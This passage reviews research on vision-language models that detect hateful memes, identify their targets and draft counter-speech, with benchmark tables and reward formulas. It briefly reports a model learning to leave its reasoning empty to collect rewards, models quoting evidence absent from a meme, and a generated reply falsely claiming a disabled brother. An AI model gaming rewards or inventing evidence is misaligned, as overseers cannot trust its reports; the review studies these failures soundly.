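with a plus sign for hateful neighbours and a minus sign for harmless ones. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) converts any number into a probability. If the wheelchair meme had two hateful neighbours with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 and a harmless one with 0.85, the sum would be 0.85 and the probability 70%. In practice accuracy kept rising with more neighbours until about 20.

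Mei and colleagues tested RA-HMD on six datasets. The table shows the accuracy of the VLM Qwen2-VL-7B after ordinary fine-tuning and after RA-HMD. In the "known" columns, the model was trained and tested on memes from the same dataset, and RA-HMD used its classifier. In the "unfamiliar" columns, the model was trained on a different dataset from the one it was tested on, and RA-HMD used the vote.

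| Dataset | Known, fine-tuning | Known, RA-HMD | Unfamiliar, fine-tuning | Unfamiliar, RA-HMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 78.6 | 82.1 | 64.1 | 69.3 |
| HarMeme (COVID-19) | 85.9 | 88.1 | 55.2 | 81.7 |
| MAMI (misogyny) | 72.4 | 79.9 | 61.9 | 75.6 |
| Harm-P (US politics) | 85.9 | 91.6 | 54.7 | 64.5 |
| MultiOFF (offensive memes) | 67.8 | 71.1 | 63.1 | 63.8 |
| PrideMM (LGBTQ+ themes) | 75.1 | 78.1 | 64.5 | 69.3 |

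RA-HMD was better in every comparison, but the gain on unfamiliar data ranged from 0.7 points on MultiOFF to 26.5 on HarMeme. The comparison also favours RA-HMD, because its database contained labelled memes from the new dataset and the fine-tuned model had none. With four of those memes in its prompt, the fine-tuned model still trailed, with an accuracy of only 62.4% on HarMeme. "Unfamiliar" therefore means that the model was not retrained on the new dataset, though RA-HMD still needed labelled memes from it.

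The second stage of training matters mainly on unfamiliar data. Leaving it out lowered accuracy on Hateful Memes by 0.7 points on known data and 2.6 points on unfamiliar data. Running both stages at once was worse, at 77.8% on known data.

The database also helps against tampering. When the researchers scattered black and white pixels over the images, the RA-HMD classifier's accuracy on Hateful Memes fell from 82.1% to 75.5%. The vote's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 76.6%, but only to 78.4% when they added tampered examples to the database. They report that training takes under four hours on one consumer graphics card.

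*All Changes May Have Invariant Principles* (Jiang, Li et al., 2026) introduces RepMD, which stores methods for designing harmful memes instead of example memes. RepMD builds a graph of the steps someone might take, such as choosing a fact and attributing it to one group, and retrieves the relevant steps to guide a VLM. It reached 81.1% accuracy on a collection of several types of harmful memes, and its accuracy fell by 2.1 points on types that the graph did not cover. The approach suits the wheelchair meme because the step "present an inability as a choice" could apply to jokes about many groups.

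### Prompting without training

The easiest detector to set up is a general VLM with written instructions. Chowdhury and colleagues tell the model that it is a content moderator, ask it to consider both image and text, and require it to answer "hateful" or "non-hateful" and then briefly justify the answer. Because the label comes first, the justification cannot improve it.

Small open models do poorly this way. Mei and colleagues report that, on Hateful Memes, LLaVA-1.5-7B was right 57.6% of the time and Qwen2-VL-7B 63.2%. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 66.4% with a general prompt and 71.3% with one tuned to the dataset. A fine-tuned version of CLIP, a much smaller model, reached 72.0%. Newer models have narrowed the gap. *FBHM* (Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) reports 68.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 70.2% for GPT-4.1 mini and 74.2% for GPT-5 mini, all without training.

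Adding labelled examples to the prompt does not always help. With 32 examples, GPT-4.1 mini improved to 72.5%, but GPT-5 mini fell to 72.8%. Each example also includes an image, so a query to an open model grows from 756 units of input to more than 21,000.

### Whether thinking first helps

"Thinking" models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This should suit memes, whose meaning often takes several steps to work out. To explain the wheelchair meme, a model must identify the wheelchair, infer that the man cannot climb the stairs, and recognise that the caption blames him for it.

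The evidence so far is mixed on whether writing an explanation first helps a model detect hateful memes. Mei and colleagues note in *ExPO-HM* that earlier explain-then-detect systems did worse than simple fine-tuning. In *Learn Before You Judge*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on the same memes in two ways, once to give only the label and once to write an explanation first. On Hateful Memes, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 75.6% of the time when it gave only the label and 72.0% when it explained first. The gap was larger for the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B, at 72.2% against 67.0%, and giving only the label also worked better on MAMI and PrideMM.

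Xu and colleagues attribute this to interference between the two tasks. That is plausible because the training loss adds up the errors on every word, so when a long explanation precedes a one-word label, most of the training signal comes from the explanation.

Their own method, ProKDA, trains the model to explain and to label in separate stages. The model first learns to write explanations based on background facts from Wikipedia, then learns to give only the label. Finally, it trains again on the memes it was least sure about. Accuracy rose from 75.6% with label training alone to 81.9% when explanations came first, and to 83.5% with the last stage. Training on explanations therefore helped, even though having the model write out its reasoning before each answer had hurt.

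Reinforcement learning can also make reasoning more useful for detection. *Can Thinking Models Think to Detect Hateful Memes?* (Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) used it to train thinking models on both labels and explanations. Xu and colleagues list the result as 81.2% accuracy on Hateful Memes. In a follow-up, *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026), adding explanations, targets and attack types to the training data raised macro-F1 from 75 to 77. Reasoning written by GPT-4.1 raised it to 78, and reinforcement learning raised it to 80, with an accuracy of 82.0%.

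The reward in this follow-up covers the label, the format, the explanation's similarity to a reference, and the length of the reasoning. The researchers included length because a model can learn to leave its reasoning empty and still earn the other rewards. The reward penalises very short reasoning but stops growing beyond a minimum length, so the model has no incentive to pad it.

These scores are not all comparable. Kmainasi and colleagues tested on the 2,000-meme set, where only 37.5% of memes are hateful, so labeling every meme harmless gives 62.5% accuracy, compared with 51% on the 1,000-meme set. Xu and colleagues' own results appear to come from the smaller set, since their macro-F1 and their F1 weighted by class size are nearly identical, as expected when the classes are balanced. For the 81.2% result, the two measures are 79.0 and 81.0, which fits the larger set. The comparison of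 two ways of training the same model within one paper is stronger evidence than the ranking across papers.

### Where detectors break

A model can score well on one benchmark by relying on a shortcut. If most training memes that show a wheelchair are hateful, it could learn to flag any wheelchair. It would label the wheelchair meme correctly, but it would also wrongly flag the confounder captioned "some buildings just don't make the effort", which supports the man. If the test set lacked that confounder, the model would appear to understand the joke.

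Three studies from 2026 test for such failures. The newest model they cover is Google's Gemini 3, from November 2025, so later models may do better.

### One joke, ten targets

In ordinary datasets, different groups appear in different kinds of memes. If a model misses a joke about Muslims and catches one about women, the reason could be the group or the style of joke. Bhaskar and colleagues built their benchmark, FBHM, to separate these two explanations. They chose 500 base memes and made ten versions of each, changing only the target. The targets are Muslims, Jews, Black people, White people, women, men, transgender people, gay people, immigrants and disabled people. The 5,000 memes cover 25 techniques, including compassionate wording with a cruel meaning, distorted lettering and harmless counter-speech. Two experts labelled the base memes independently, and their agreement had a kappa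 of 0.84.

Scores fell sharply from the Facebook test set to FBHM. Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned on the Facebook memes, fell from a macro-F1 of 74.1 to 45.5. Without fine-tuning, GPT-5 mini fell from 73.6 to 50.2 and GPT-4.1 mini from 70.0 to 52.4. Two thirds of the FBHM memes are hateful, so labeling them by coin toss would score about 49, and calling every meme hateful would score 40. Mistral's open model Pixtral scored 41.5 on FBHM without fine-tuning, which suggests that it labeled nearly every meme hateful.

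Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the models rely on shortcuts specific to their training data, such as biases about certain groups. The results by group only partly support this. With 32 examples in its prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B had a macro-F1 of roughly 40 to 50 for all ten groups. A meme's technique therefore seems to matter more than the group it targets. The researchers chose techniques they knew current models handle badly, so FBHM measures performance on hard cases rather than on a typical feed.

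FBHM may also underrepresent the many hateful memes that depend on a stereotype about one group. The researchers kept only base memes that would work against any of the intended targets. The wheelchair meme would not qualify, because its joke depends on the man being unable to climb stairs and would not work with a photograph of an able-bodied immigrant.

Many of the hateful memes that models missed used codes, such as writing skin colours as the hexadecimal numbers that web designers use. Others framed an insult as praise or as an "opposite day" joke. Distorted lettering was the largest source of false positives, because it garbled the harmless words and left a group's name readable. Models also flagged counter-speech that quoted hostile words to reject them, so a platform using such a detector could remove replies defending the targets.

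The researchers then tried to repair the models with 500 FBHM memes made from 50 of the base memes. Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B with LoRA left its score at 46.6, and putting 32 of the examples in its prompt brought it to 48.7. Steering vectors, which are learned values added to the model's internal state at each layer without changing its weights, raised the score to 72.8. The same method helped another open model, InternVL-3.5, much less, from 46.8 to 52.5. The 500 memes came from the same catalogue of techniques as the test, so the gain is evidence that some models adapt quickly to known techniques, but weaker evidence about uncatalogued ones.

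### When the post changes the meaning

People usually share a meme with a few words of their own, and those words can reverse its meaning. The sofa meme is harmless alone, but it would attack disabled people if the poster wrote "how the disabled spend their day" above it.

*Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (Xing, Chai and colleagues, 2026) presents M3, a set of 2,455 memes with their accompanying posts. Of these, 1,400 come from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum with little moderation. Another 526 come from X and 529 from the Chinese platform Weibo. Three AI models proposed the labels, people reviewed the cases where the models disagreed, and three graduates voted on whether to keep each item. The final set has 1,318 hateful and 1,137 normal memes.

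The researchers tested eight models without training them, first with the meme alone and then with the meme and its post. With the post, accuracy fell for five models, rose for two and stayed the same for one, even though the post should have helped.

| Model | Accuracy, meme alone | Accuracy, meme and post |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.3 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 86.8 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.3 | 85.5 |
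| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| Gemini 3 | 67.0 | 73.4 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the best accuracy, but it was also one of the three models that proposed the labels, so its score partly measures agreement with itself. The high scores for memes alone also suggest that the label depends on the post in only a minority of cases. M3 may therefore be a weaker test of context than intended, but adding the posts still should not have lowered the accuracy of a model that used them well.

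GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, the only explicitly "thinking" model in the test, was very cautious about flagging memes. Given the meme alone, it found only 58% of the hateful memes, but 98% of those it flagged were hateful. Gemini 3 was even more cautious, finding 42% with the meme alone and 60% with the post. On the Weibo memes, it wrongly flagged none even with the post, but it found only 17% of the hateful ones. Xing and colleagues suggest that safety training or the choice of threshold may push models towards "safe" answers, especially in languages other than English.

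### Reading the justifications

A model's written justifications can show how it fails. In an August 2026 study, Chowdhury and colleagues had LLaVA-7B, Qwen2-7B, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku each label 500 Facebook memes, half of them hateful, once without examples and once with three. The researchers then read the justifications for the misclassified memes and sorted the failures into five types: sensitivity to the prompt, correct labels with faulty reasoning, misread context, overreaction to keywords, and missed coded hate.

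GPT-4o mini did best. With examples in its prompt, it found 57% of the hateful memes, and 68% of the memes it flagged were hateful. Qwen2-7B found only 32%, and 71% of the memes it flagged were hateful. Some of the other figures contain errors. For instance, Claude 3 Haiku's results without examples imply two different false-positive rates on the same 250 harmless memes.

All four models missed a hateful meme that mocked a child with cancer, and the published justifications describe it as a harmless joke. LLaVA-7B and Claude 3 Haiku made the opposite mistake with a harmless meme that contained the word "Jewish", calling it hateful and describing derogatory language that was not there. Another hateful meme paired a distressing photograph of an immigrant family at the border with a caption about a family trip. Qwen2-7B correctly described the border agent, the family and the irony of the caption,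 but still labelled the meme harmless.

The study illustrates each type of failure with one or two memes and does not count how often each occurs, so it cannot show which type matters most. The four models are also small or old by current standards. But Qwen2-7B's mistake suggests that a model could fail on the wheelchair meme by listing the man, the stairs and the remark about effort without connecting them.

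## Identifying who is attacked and how

Conversely, a model can reach the right label with the wrong explanation. In one meme from *HarmTrace*, the caption mentions a man, while the word "dishwasher" demeans the woman in the picture. The trained model correctly labelled the meme harmful and placed it in the gender category, but it named the man as the target. A reply based on that answer would defend men, although the meme insults women. In another meme, the caption attacks a girl who isn't in the picture, but the model named the pictured Black man as the target.

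A model can get the evidence wrong as well as the target. Chowdhury and colleagues describe a meme attacking feminists that LLaVA-7B correctly classified as hateful, but the phrase it quoted as evidence did not appear in the meme.

A correct label is weak evidence that a model understood a meme, because many wrong readings lead to the same label. A model could take the wheelchair meme for an attack on the unemployed or a joke about old age and still answer "hateful". Training on yes-or-no labels has the same weakness, since it reinforces whichever reading produced the right answer.

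*Small Cues, Big Consequences* attributes part of the problem to models that summarize the whole image and the whole caption, which can lose a small but decisive detail. Its classifier, MemePIVOT, also matches individual words with individual image patches, and leaves those without a counterpart unmatched. It reached an F1 of 76.9 on the benchmark's hate memes, but it outputs only a label, so a reply writer would not learn from it whom to defend.

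ExPO-HM identifies the protected group and the type of attack, while HarmTrace identifies the specific people attacked and marks where they appear.

### Training on the rules before the verdict

In ExPO-HM (2025), Mei and colleagues found that models' explanations often missed which group a meme attacked or which rule it broke. Human moderators study a manual, practise on detailed categories and then make the overall judgement, rather than learning from yes-or-no labels alone. ExPO-HM copies this order.

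Training starts with a warm-up stage of ordinary fine-tuning. An expert condensed each dataset's annotation guidelines into a short policy manual, which is included in the model's instructions. For the Facebook memes, one question lists the seven attack types with one-line definitions, such as "Belittling or making jokes about a group" for mocking. Another question lists the five protected groups. The model learns to answer with only the label, so the correct answers for the wheelchair meme are "mocking" and "disability".

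The second stage is reinforcement learning with a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It compares the reward for each answer with the rewards for the whole group of answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. In the first half of this stage, all questions are detailed ones about attack types or targets. In the second half, these alternate with yes-or-no questions. Mei and colleagues tried other schedules and got similar results as long as the detailed questions came first.

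### Rewarding a decisive answer

The reward for one answer has three parts:

reward = format + accuracy + w × decisiveness.

The format part is 1 if the answer follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. The accuracy part is 1 for a correct yes-or-no decision and 0 for a wrong one. On questions with several possible labels, the accuracy part gives partial credit and deducts some for listing too many labels.

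The decisiveness part uses conditional decision entropy (CDE), which measures how undecided the model remains after writing its explanation:

CDE = −Σ p(d | e, x) log p(d | e, x).

Here x is the meme with its question, e is the explanation, and the sum runs over the possible decisions d. Suppose that, after explaining the wheelchair meme, the model assigns a probability of 98% to "yes, hateful" and 2% to "no". With natural logarithms, the CDE is −(0.98 ln 0.98 + 0.02 ln 0.02), or about 0.10. At 60% and 40% it is about 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for an even split.

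Mei and colleagues set two CDE thresholds, 0.1 and 0.5, and a weight w of 0.2. The reward for a right decision is w if its CDE is at most 0.1 and zero if its CDE is at least 0.5, with a proportional amount in between. The reward for a wrong decision is −w/4 if its CDE is at most 0.1. Above 0.1, the reward rises from zero to w at a CDE of 0.5.

The published formulas multiply the decisiveness reward by w twice, once when defining it and again when adding it to the other parts. Taken literally, they would cap its contribution at 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The accompanying text gives the maximum as w, so the researchers presumably intended 0.2. The table lists the total reward under both readings for a correctly formatted answer to a yes-or-no question.

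| Decision | CDE | Decisiveness, w once | Total, w once | Total, w twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, held at 98% | 0.10 | +0.20 | 2.20 | 2.04 |
| Right, held at 60% | 0.67 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Wrong, held at 60% | 0.67 | +0.20 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Wrong, held at 98% | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

A hesitant wrong answer earns the same decisiveness reward as a confident right one. A right answer always earns another full point for accuracy, so this doesn't encourage wrong answers. The ranking of the four cases is also the same under both interpretations of w.

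The size of w often makes no difference. Suppose the model gives two correct answers to the wheelchair meme, one with 98% confidence and the other with 60%. Their rewards are 2.20 and 2.00 if w is applied once, and 2.04 and 2.00 if it is applied twice. In both cases, dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1. Without the decisiveness part of the reward, both answers would earn 2.00 and have an advantage of zero, so the model would learn nothing from the pair. The size of w matters when a group mixes right and wrong answers, because it then affects how much decisiveness counts relative to accuracy.

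The base of the logarithm also matters slightly. An appendix gives entropy in bits, which would put the 98% decision at 0.14, just above the lower threshold, and reduce its decisiveness reward from 0.20 to about 0.18.

None of this checks the explanation. If the model explains the wheelchair meme as an insult to old people and then answers "yes" with 98% certainty, it earns the full 2.20. The question about protected groups would expose the error, because "disability" is the only right answer. The detailed questions are therefore essential to ExPO-HM, and the CDE reward mainly sharpens what the model has learned from them.

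### What each part contributes

Mei and colleagues tested ExPO-HM on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. They compared it with GRPO, which had the same computing budget but used only the format and accuracy rewards, and then added the parts of ExPO-HM one at a time. The scores below are for the Facebook memes, with macro-F1 in the first column and pooled scores (micro-F1) in the other two.

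| System | Hateful or not | Attack type | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, label only | 75.0 | 64.7 | 71.1 |
| GRPO baseline | 74.5 | 61.2 | 64.5 |
| With the policy manual | 75.8 | 70.8 | 70.2 |
| With detailed questions first | 78.4 | 74.3 | 76.1 |
| With the CDE reward (full ExPO-HM) | 81.1 | 75.6 | 77.2 |

ExPO-HM beat simple fine-tuning by 6.1 points on hatefulness, 10.9 on attack types and 6.1 on targets. The gains on the two more detailed questions, attack types and targets, are large. ExPO-HM beat the GRPO baseline by wider margins (6.6, 14.4 and 12.7 points) because that baseline did worse than fine-tuning on all three.

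The manual brought the largest improvement on attack types, and the order of the questions brought the largest on targets. The CDE reward added 2.7 points on the yes-or-no question but only 1.3 on attack types and 1.1 on targets. Asking detailed questions first also made the explanations longer, averaging 52 tokens (words or pieces of words) on yes-or-no questions, compared with 28 under standard GRPO.

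The parts overlap, so these steps don't isolate each one's contribution. In another experiment, the researchers kept the question order and the CDE reward but warmed the model up on detailed labels without the manual's definitions. It scored 78.9, 73.4 and 73.4. The manual added only 2.2 points on attack types once the other parts were in place, compared with 9.6 when it came first.

Warming up on yes-or-no labels made the model worse. After the same reinforcement learning, it scored 66.8 on attack types and 70.1 on targets, compared with 69.3 and 72.1 for a model with no warm-up. Warming up on human-written explanations worked better, at 72.3 and 73.2, but not as well as the manual. Mei and colleagues attribute this shortfall to the explanations differing from what the model would write.

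The improvement also carried over to other datasets. On MAMI, the F1 for types of misogyny rose from 63.7 under GRPO to 73.0. On PrideMM, the F1 for targets rose from 60.1 to 65.1, although the target labels there distinguish only between an individual, a community, an organisation and nobody in particular.

Xu and colleagues' ProKDA later scored higher than ExPO-HM at deciding whether a meme is hateful, but they did not test it on identifying targets or attack types, where ExPO-HM gained most.

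### Results for each group and attack

The pooled scores include harmless memes, the easiest class, with an F1 of about 85. Scores for the other classes are lower. Several classes are tiny, so the number of test memes matters.

| Class | Test memes | GRPO baseline | ExPO-HM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dehumanising | 104 | 36.5 | 62.1 |
| Inferiority | 35 | 12.0 | 46.0 |
| Mocking | 29 | 18.4 | 60.0 |
| Inciting violence | 23 | 23.4 | 59.5 |
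| Exclusion | 8 | 21.7 | 61.2 |
| Contempt | 6 | 5.4 | 53.3 |
| Slurs | 4 | 22.2 | 66.7 |
| Religion | 77 | 64.0 | 67.1 |
| Race | 63 | 49.1 | 51.5 |
| Sex | 46 | 54.9 | 58.8 |
| Nationality | 20 | 23.1 | 61.1 |
| Disability | 17 | 35.7 | 51.9 |

The simple average over the seven attack types rose from 19.9 to 58.4. The average over the five protected groups rose from 45.4 to 58.1, mostly because of nationality and disability. Scores for religion, race and sex rose by only 2 to 4 points. The figures for contempt and slurs are based on ten memes in total, so another test set could easily give different results. The gains on dehumanising, inferiority and mocking are based on more memes.

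For the wheelchair meme, the relevant scores are 60.0 for mocking and 51.9 for disability. A platform using ExPO-HM to choose replies would often defend the wrong people or object to the wrong kind of attack, though much less often than with the baseline.

### How good the explanations are

The explanations matter because a reply could draw on them. Mei and colleagues had GPT-4o mini compare model explanations with human-written ones on a scale from 0 to 10. ExPO-HM scored 6.2 and the baseline 5.2. GPT-5 gave them lower scores, 5.0 and 4.1, and three open models also ranked ExPO-HM first. The 246 memes used in this test come from the set that the researchers used to choose training settings and checkpoints, so the scores may be slightly too high.

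Three crowd workers also rated each explanation from 0 to 4, with the human-written explanation in view. A score of 2 means that a moderator could use the explanation only after major edits, and a 3 means that light editing would be enough. ExPO-HM averaged 2.2 and the baseline 1.6. The raters judged that the decision followed from the explanation in every case for ExPO-HM and in 96% of cases for the baseline, but a decision can follow from a mistaken explanation.

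One published example, which resembles the wheelchair meme, shows a wheelchair and a caption that compares a disabled person to food. The baseline classified it as harmless wordplay that targeted nobody, while ExPO-HM classified it as hateful and generated an explanation that the joke dehumanises a person in a wheelchair.

Other examples counted as successes have weaker explanations. In one, a caption about a dishwasher demeans a woman covered in foam. ExPO-HM labelled the meme hateful and explained that the word "dishwasher" reduces "a person to a machine", but did not mention women. It also correctly labelled a picture of dogs captioned as a group of men, but added a complaint about prejudice against animals. Someone drafting a reply from either explanation would still have to work out the real insult.

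Both systems missed memes that needed several steps of inference or outside knowledge. One meme uses a nonsensical sentence to portray a person as unintelligent, and neither model connected this with intellectual disability, although the manual includes disability. Another alludes to the attacks of 11 September 2001 to stir up hostility to immigrants, and the models did not identify the group under attack.

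The researchers also tested whether decisiveness correlates with the quality of explanations. Across 60 results from different models, training methods and random seeds, lower CDE went with higher scores from the AI judge (correlation −0.78). Each result is an average for a whole system, so the correlation shows that better-trained systems are more decisive and explain better, but not that a system's most decisive explanations are its best ones.

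A platform could not rely on low confidence to find the memes that need a human check, because ExPO-HM is, on average, very confident even when it is wrong. Its average CDE was 0.019 for right decisions and 0.048 for wrong ones. Mei and colleagues call this a clear separation, and the baseline was slightly more certain when wrong than when right. But a CDE of 0.048 corresponds to about 99% confidence in a decision, which is in the range that ExPO-HM's own reward penalises as overconfident. ExPO-HM's confidence still matched its accuracy more closely than the baseline's did, with an average gap of 0.16 instead of 0.22.

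### A five-part record of the target

ExPO-HM identifies the target of the wheelchair meme only as "disability". Writing a reply may require knowing exactly who is under attack, and a moderator may want to see the evidence. *HarmTrace*, a paper from August 2026, introduces the Meme3W dataset to test for these details. It contains 10,662 memes, of which 4,418 are harmful. Each meme's record has five fields: the label, the broad category of the target, the specific people attacked, the words in the caption that mention them, and boxes drawn around them in the image. Meme3W has no field for the type of attack.

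Three AI models drafted a record for every meme. Two trained graduate students then checked each meme independently, with the drafts in random order and the models' names hidden, and could change any field. A third student reviewed disagreements, and the three settled them by discussion. Before discussion, the annotators' kappa for the category was 0.91, and their agreement on the specific people, the phrase and the boxes was between 0.81 and 0.82, using measures suited to each field.

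People who edit an AI's draft may accept its mistakes. To test this, the researchers had annotators label 200 memes without drafts and compared the results with the final records. Agreement was 0.90 for the category and about 0.80 for the other three fields, so the drafts seem to have had only a modest influence. Even a careful person working alone would probably not match the final record every time.

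### Why one wrong field fails the whole record

The benchmark's main score is Joint Record Accuracy (JRA):

JRA = harmful memes with all five fields correct / all harmful memes.

The label and category must match the reference exactly. The target's name must have a word-overlap F1 of at least 0.7 with the reference, after a fixed list merges equivalents such as "Muslims" and "Muslim people". The phrase from the caption must also reach 0.7. For the image, the area shared by the predicted and reference boxes, divided by the total area they cover, must be at least 0.5. If the reference has no phrase or no box, the prediction must leave that field empty.

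Here is a nearly perfect record for the wheelchair meme.

| Field | Reference | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Harmful | Harmful | Correct |
| Category | Health condition | Health condition | Correct |
| People attacked | Disabled people | Disabled people | Correct |
| Phrase in the caption | None | "some people" | Wrong |
| Region of the image | Man in the wheelchair | Man in the wheelchair | Correct |

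The caption never names disabled people, so the phrase field should be empty. This error alone gives the record a score of zero, the same as if the model had labeled the meme harmless. Under such a strict rule, even fairly good models are likely to score low. If a model got each of the four target fields right 80% of the time, and the errors were independent, 41% of its records would pass.

JRA is useful for checking that a whole record is trustworthy, but it doesn't measure exactly what matters for a reply. The wrong phrase above would do little harm because the reply would still defend disabled people, while naming the wrong people would ruin the reply. JRA penalizes both errors equally. It also leaves out harmless memes, so a system could flag all of them without lowering its score.

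### Training on the label and the target separately

The researchers' training method, also called HarmTrace, starts with fine-tuning on worked examples. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote reasoning and a record for each of the 9,066 training memes, and the researchers kept the 6,005 whose records were correct. The target's name is often only a word or two in a long answer, so it barely affects an ordinary training loss. HarmTrace gives those words ten times the weight of the others.

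In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model writes eight answers to each meme, and there are two rewards. The label reward is 0 or 1. The target reward runs from 0 to 1, and only answers that correctly label a harmful meme are eligible for it. The category and the people attacked each count for 0.25, the phrase and the region for 0.20 each, and leaving the right fields empty for 0.10. If the reference has no phrase, the phrase is not scored and the other weights are scaled up.

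Under these rules, the nearly perfect record above loses only the 0.10 for the field it should have left empty. Its target reward is (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.20) / 0.80, or about 0.88, so the model gets credit for a nearly correct answer even though the record's JRA is zero.

The method computes separate advantages for the label reward and the target reward, then adds them. If the rewards were combined first, they would share one average, and an answer could gain from a correct label even if it named the wrong people.

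Comparing target rewards only between attempts can reinforce a wrong answer. Suppose a second answer to the wheelchair meme gets everything right except the people attacked, whom it calls "hospital patients", and earns about 0.69. The two answers then have advantages of +1 and −1, so training strongly reinforces the higher-scoring one even though it is wrong. If both answers had made the same mistake, their rewards would be equal and their advantages zero, so the model would learn nothing about the target.

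The proposed remedy is a "virtual positive anchor", an imaginary perfect answer with a reward of 1 that is used only to calculate the average and standard deviation. With the anchor, the first pair's advantages become about +0.16 and −1.30, so the better answer is only slightly encouraged. If both answers earn the same reward, both advantages become −0.71, and training pushes the model away from their shared mistake.

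### How complete the records are

The test set has 1,063 memes, of which 438 are harmful. In the table, label accuracy covers all the memes, and the other columns cover only the harmful ones. The score for identifying the people attacked is the average word overlap with the reference.

| System | Label accuracy | JRA | Category | People attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 73.75 | 17.58 | 60.05 | 46.35 |
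| GPT-5.2 | 75.92 | 28.31 | 62.56 | 60.73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.88 | 47.95 | 79.91 | 73.29 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with ExPO-HM's reinforcement learning | 78.93 | 48.86 | 70.55 | 65.53 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with HarmTrace | 80.15 | 52.51 | 72.60 | 68.72 |

The three untrained systems have almost the same label accuracy, but their JRA differs by up to 30 points. Even Gemini 3 Flash, which chose the right category for 350 of the 438 harmful memes, produced a complete record for only 210. It may have had a small advantage, because it was one of the three models whose drafts the annotators edited. Despite its 235 billion parameters, the largest Qwen3-VL model reached a JRA of only 21.46%.

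HarmTrace raised the JRA of Qwen3-VL-8B from 17.58% to 52.51%, or from 77 complete records to 230, and that of InternVL3-8B, another open model, from 6.62% to 49.09%. However, Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate than HarmTrace at naming the people attacked, the most important step for writing replies, at 73.29 against 68.72. It also scored higher on the category.

Ordinary fine-tuning produced nearly three quarters of HarmTrace's gain, raising JRA to 43.15%. Extra weight on the target's name added 2.7 points, standard GRPO added another 3.2, and the separate rewards and the anchor together added 3.4. Reinforcement learning could not replace the fine-tuning, since even the complete method reached only 22.37% when fine-tuning was left out. Some of the early gain may have come simply from learning how to fill in the record.

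HarmTrace's lead over standard GRPO is statistically fragile, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.23 to 6.85 points. However, it was at least 3.2 points in all 25 combinations of thresholds that the researchers tried for the target's name and the phrase.

The table's comparison with ExPO-HM is less informative than it looks. HarmTrace did not have ExPO-HM's warm-up data for this task, so it applied ExPO-HM's reinforcement learning to its own fine-tuned model, using the version from before the extra weight on the target's name was added. From the same starting point, HarmTrace's reinforcement learning reached 49.54% and ExPO-HM's reached 48.86%, a difference of only three memes.

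HarmTrace's results also varied by target. Its JRA was 62.16% for religion and caste, 56.31% for gender and 56.16% for group background. It was 26.92% for health condition, the category that includes the wheelchair meme, or 21 complete records out of 78. Standard GRPO did slightly better, with 22. The category is broad, which may make its targets harder to identify than women or Muslims.

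## Choosing the strategy, evidence and audience of a reply

Once a system has worked out that the wheelchair meme mocks disabled people, it must choose what kind of reply to write. It could correct the false claim about effort, object to the joke or speak up for the man. Most research on this choice concerns written hate speech, and systems that answer memes use strategies, training data and some methods from that research.

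### The main strategies

Most lists of strategies go back to a 2016 study of Twitter by Susan Benesch and colleagues. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024), a review of 100 papers from computer science and the social sciences, lists eight types from the 2016 study. Later researchers split one of them, tone, into positive and hostile language, added questions as a type, and dropped the use of pictures and video, although a picture might be a natural answer to a meme. The table applies the most common strategies to the wheelchair meme.

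| Strategy | Reply to the wheelchair meme |
|---|---|
| Correcting facts | "Effort won't get a wheelchair up a staircase. A ramp will." |
| Pointing out contradictions | "You take the lift to the tenth floor, and he's the one not making an effort?" |
| Warning of consequences | "Your colleagues can see this, and one of them may use a wheelchair." |
| Appealing to empathy | "Imagine being stuck at the bottom of those stairs and finding this in your feed." |
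| Denouncing | "Mocking a man for using a wheelchair is ableist. Please take it down." |
| Humour | "The staircase hasn't moved in years either, and nobody calls it lazy." |
| Asking questions | "What should he have done differently?" |

Warnings can turn into threats. The review by Chung and colleagues includes a sample warning to someone who wrote an anti-immigrant post, saying that hateful content is illegal and that the police will come. The wheelchair meme may well be legal, so the same warning could be both false and threatening. Bonaldi (2025) says in *Machines Against Rage*, a doctoral thesis on generating counter-speech, that warnings should never become threats and that a hostile tone can discourage other people from joining in.

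Benesch's list also includes affiliation, in which the writer claims common ground with the author or the people attacked. "My brother uses a wheelchair" is a strong opening when a person writes it, but the claim is false when a program generates it.

Researchers disagree about whether replies should use facts. *CrowdCounter* (2024), a dataset of replies sorted by strategy, has no factual category, on the grounds that factual replies are not a recommended strategy. Some systems, however, search the web for facts to put in their replies. The disagreement is partly about whether corrections change readers' minds, and settling that takes experiments with readers.

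Bonaldi describes a simpler scheme with three types of reply: rejecting the premise, calling the content hateful, and expressing solidarity with the people attacked. The last two also work against memes that make no claim, such as the wheelchair photograph captioned only with laughing faces.

### Who reads the reply

A public reply has at least three kinds of reader, and Chung and colleagues describe what counter-speakers want from each. A reply meant to change the author's mind usually addresses them directly and relies on facts, empathy or common ground. For the wheelchair meme, it might be "I don't think you meant it this way, but he can't get up those stairs however hard he tries."

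More often, counter-speakers write for bystanders, especially those who have not formed a firm opinion. They can then discuss the post instead of addressing its author, and can use humour or expose a contradiction even if the author resents it. An example is "The only thing missing from this picture is a ramp."

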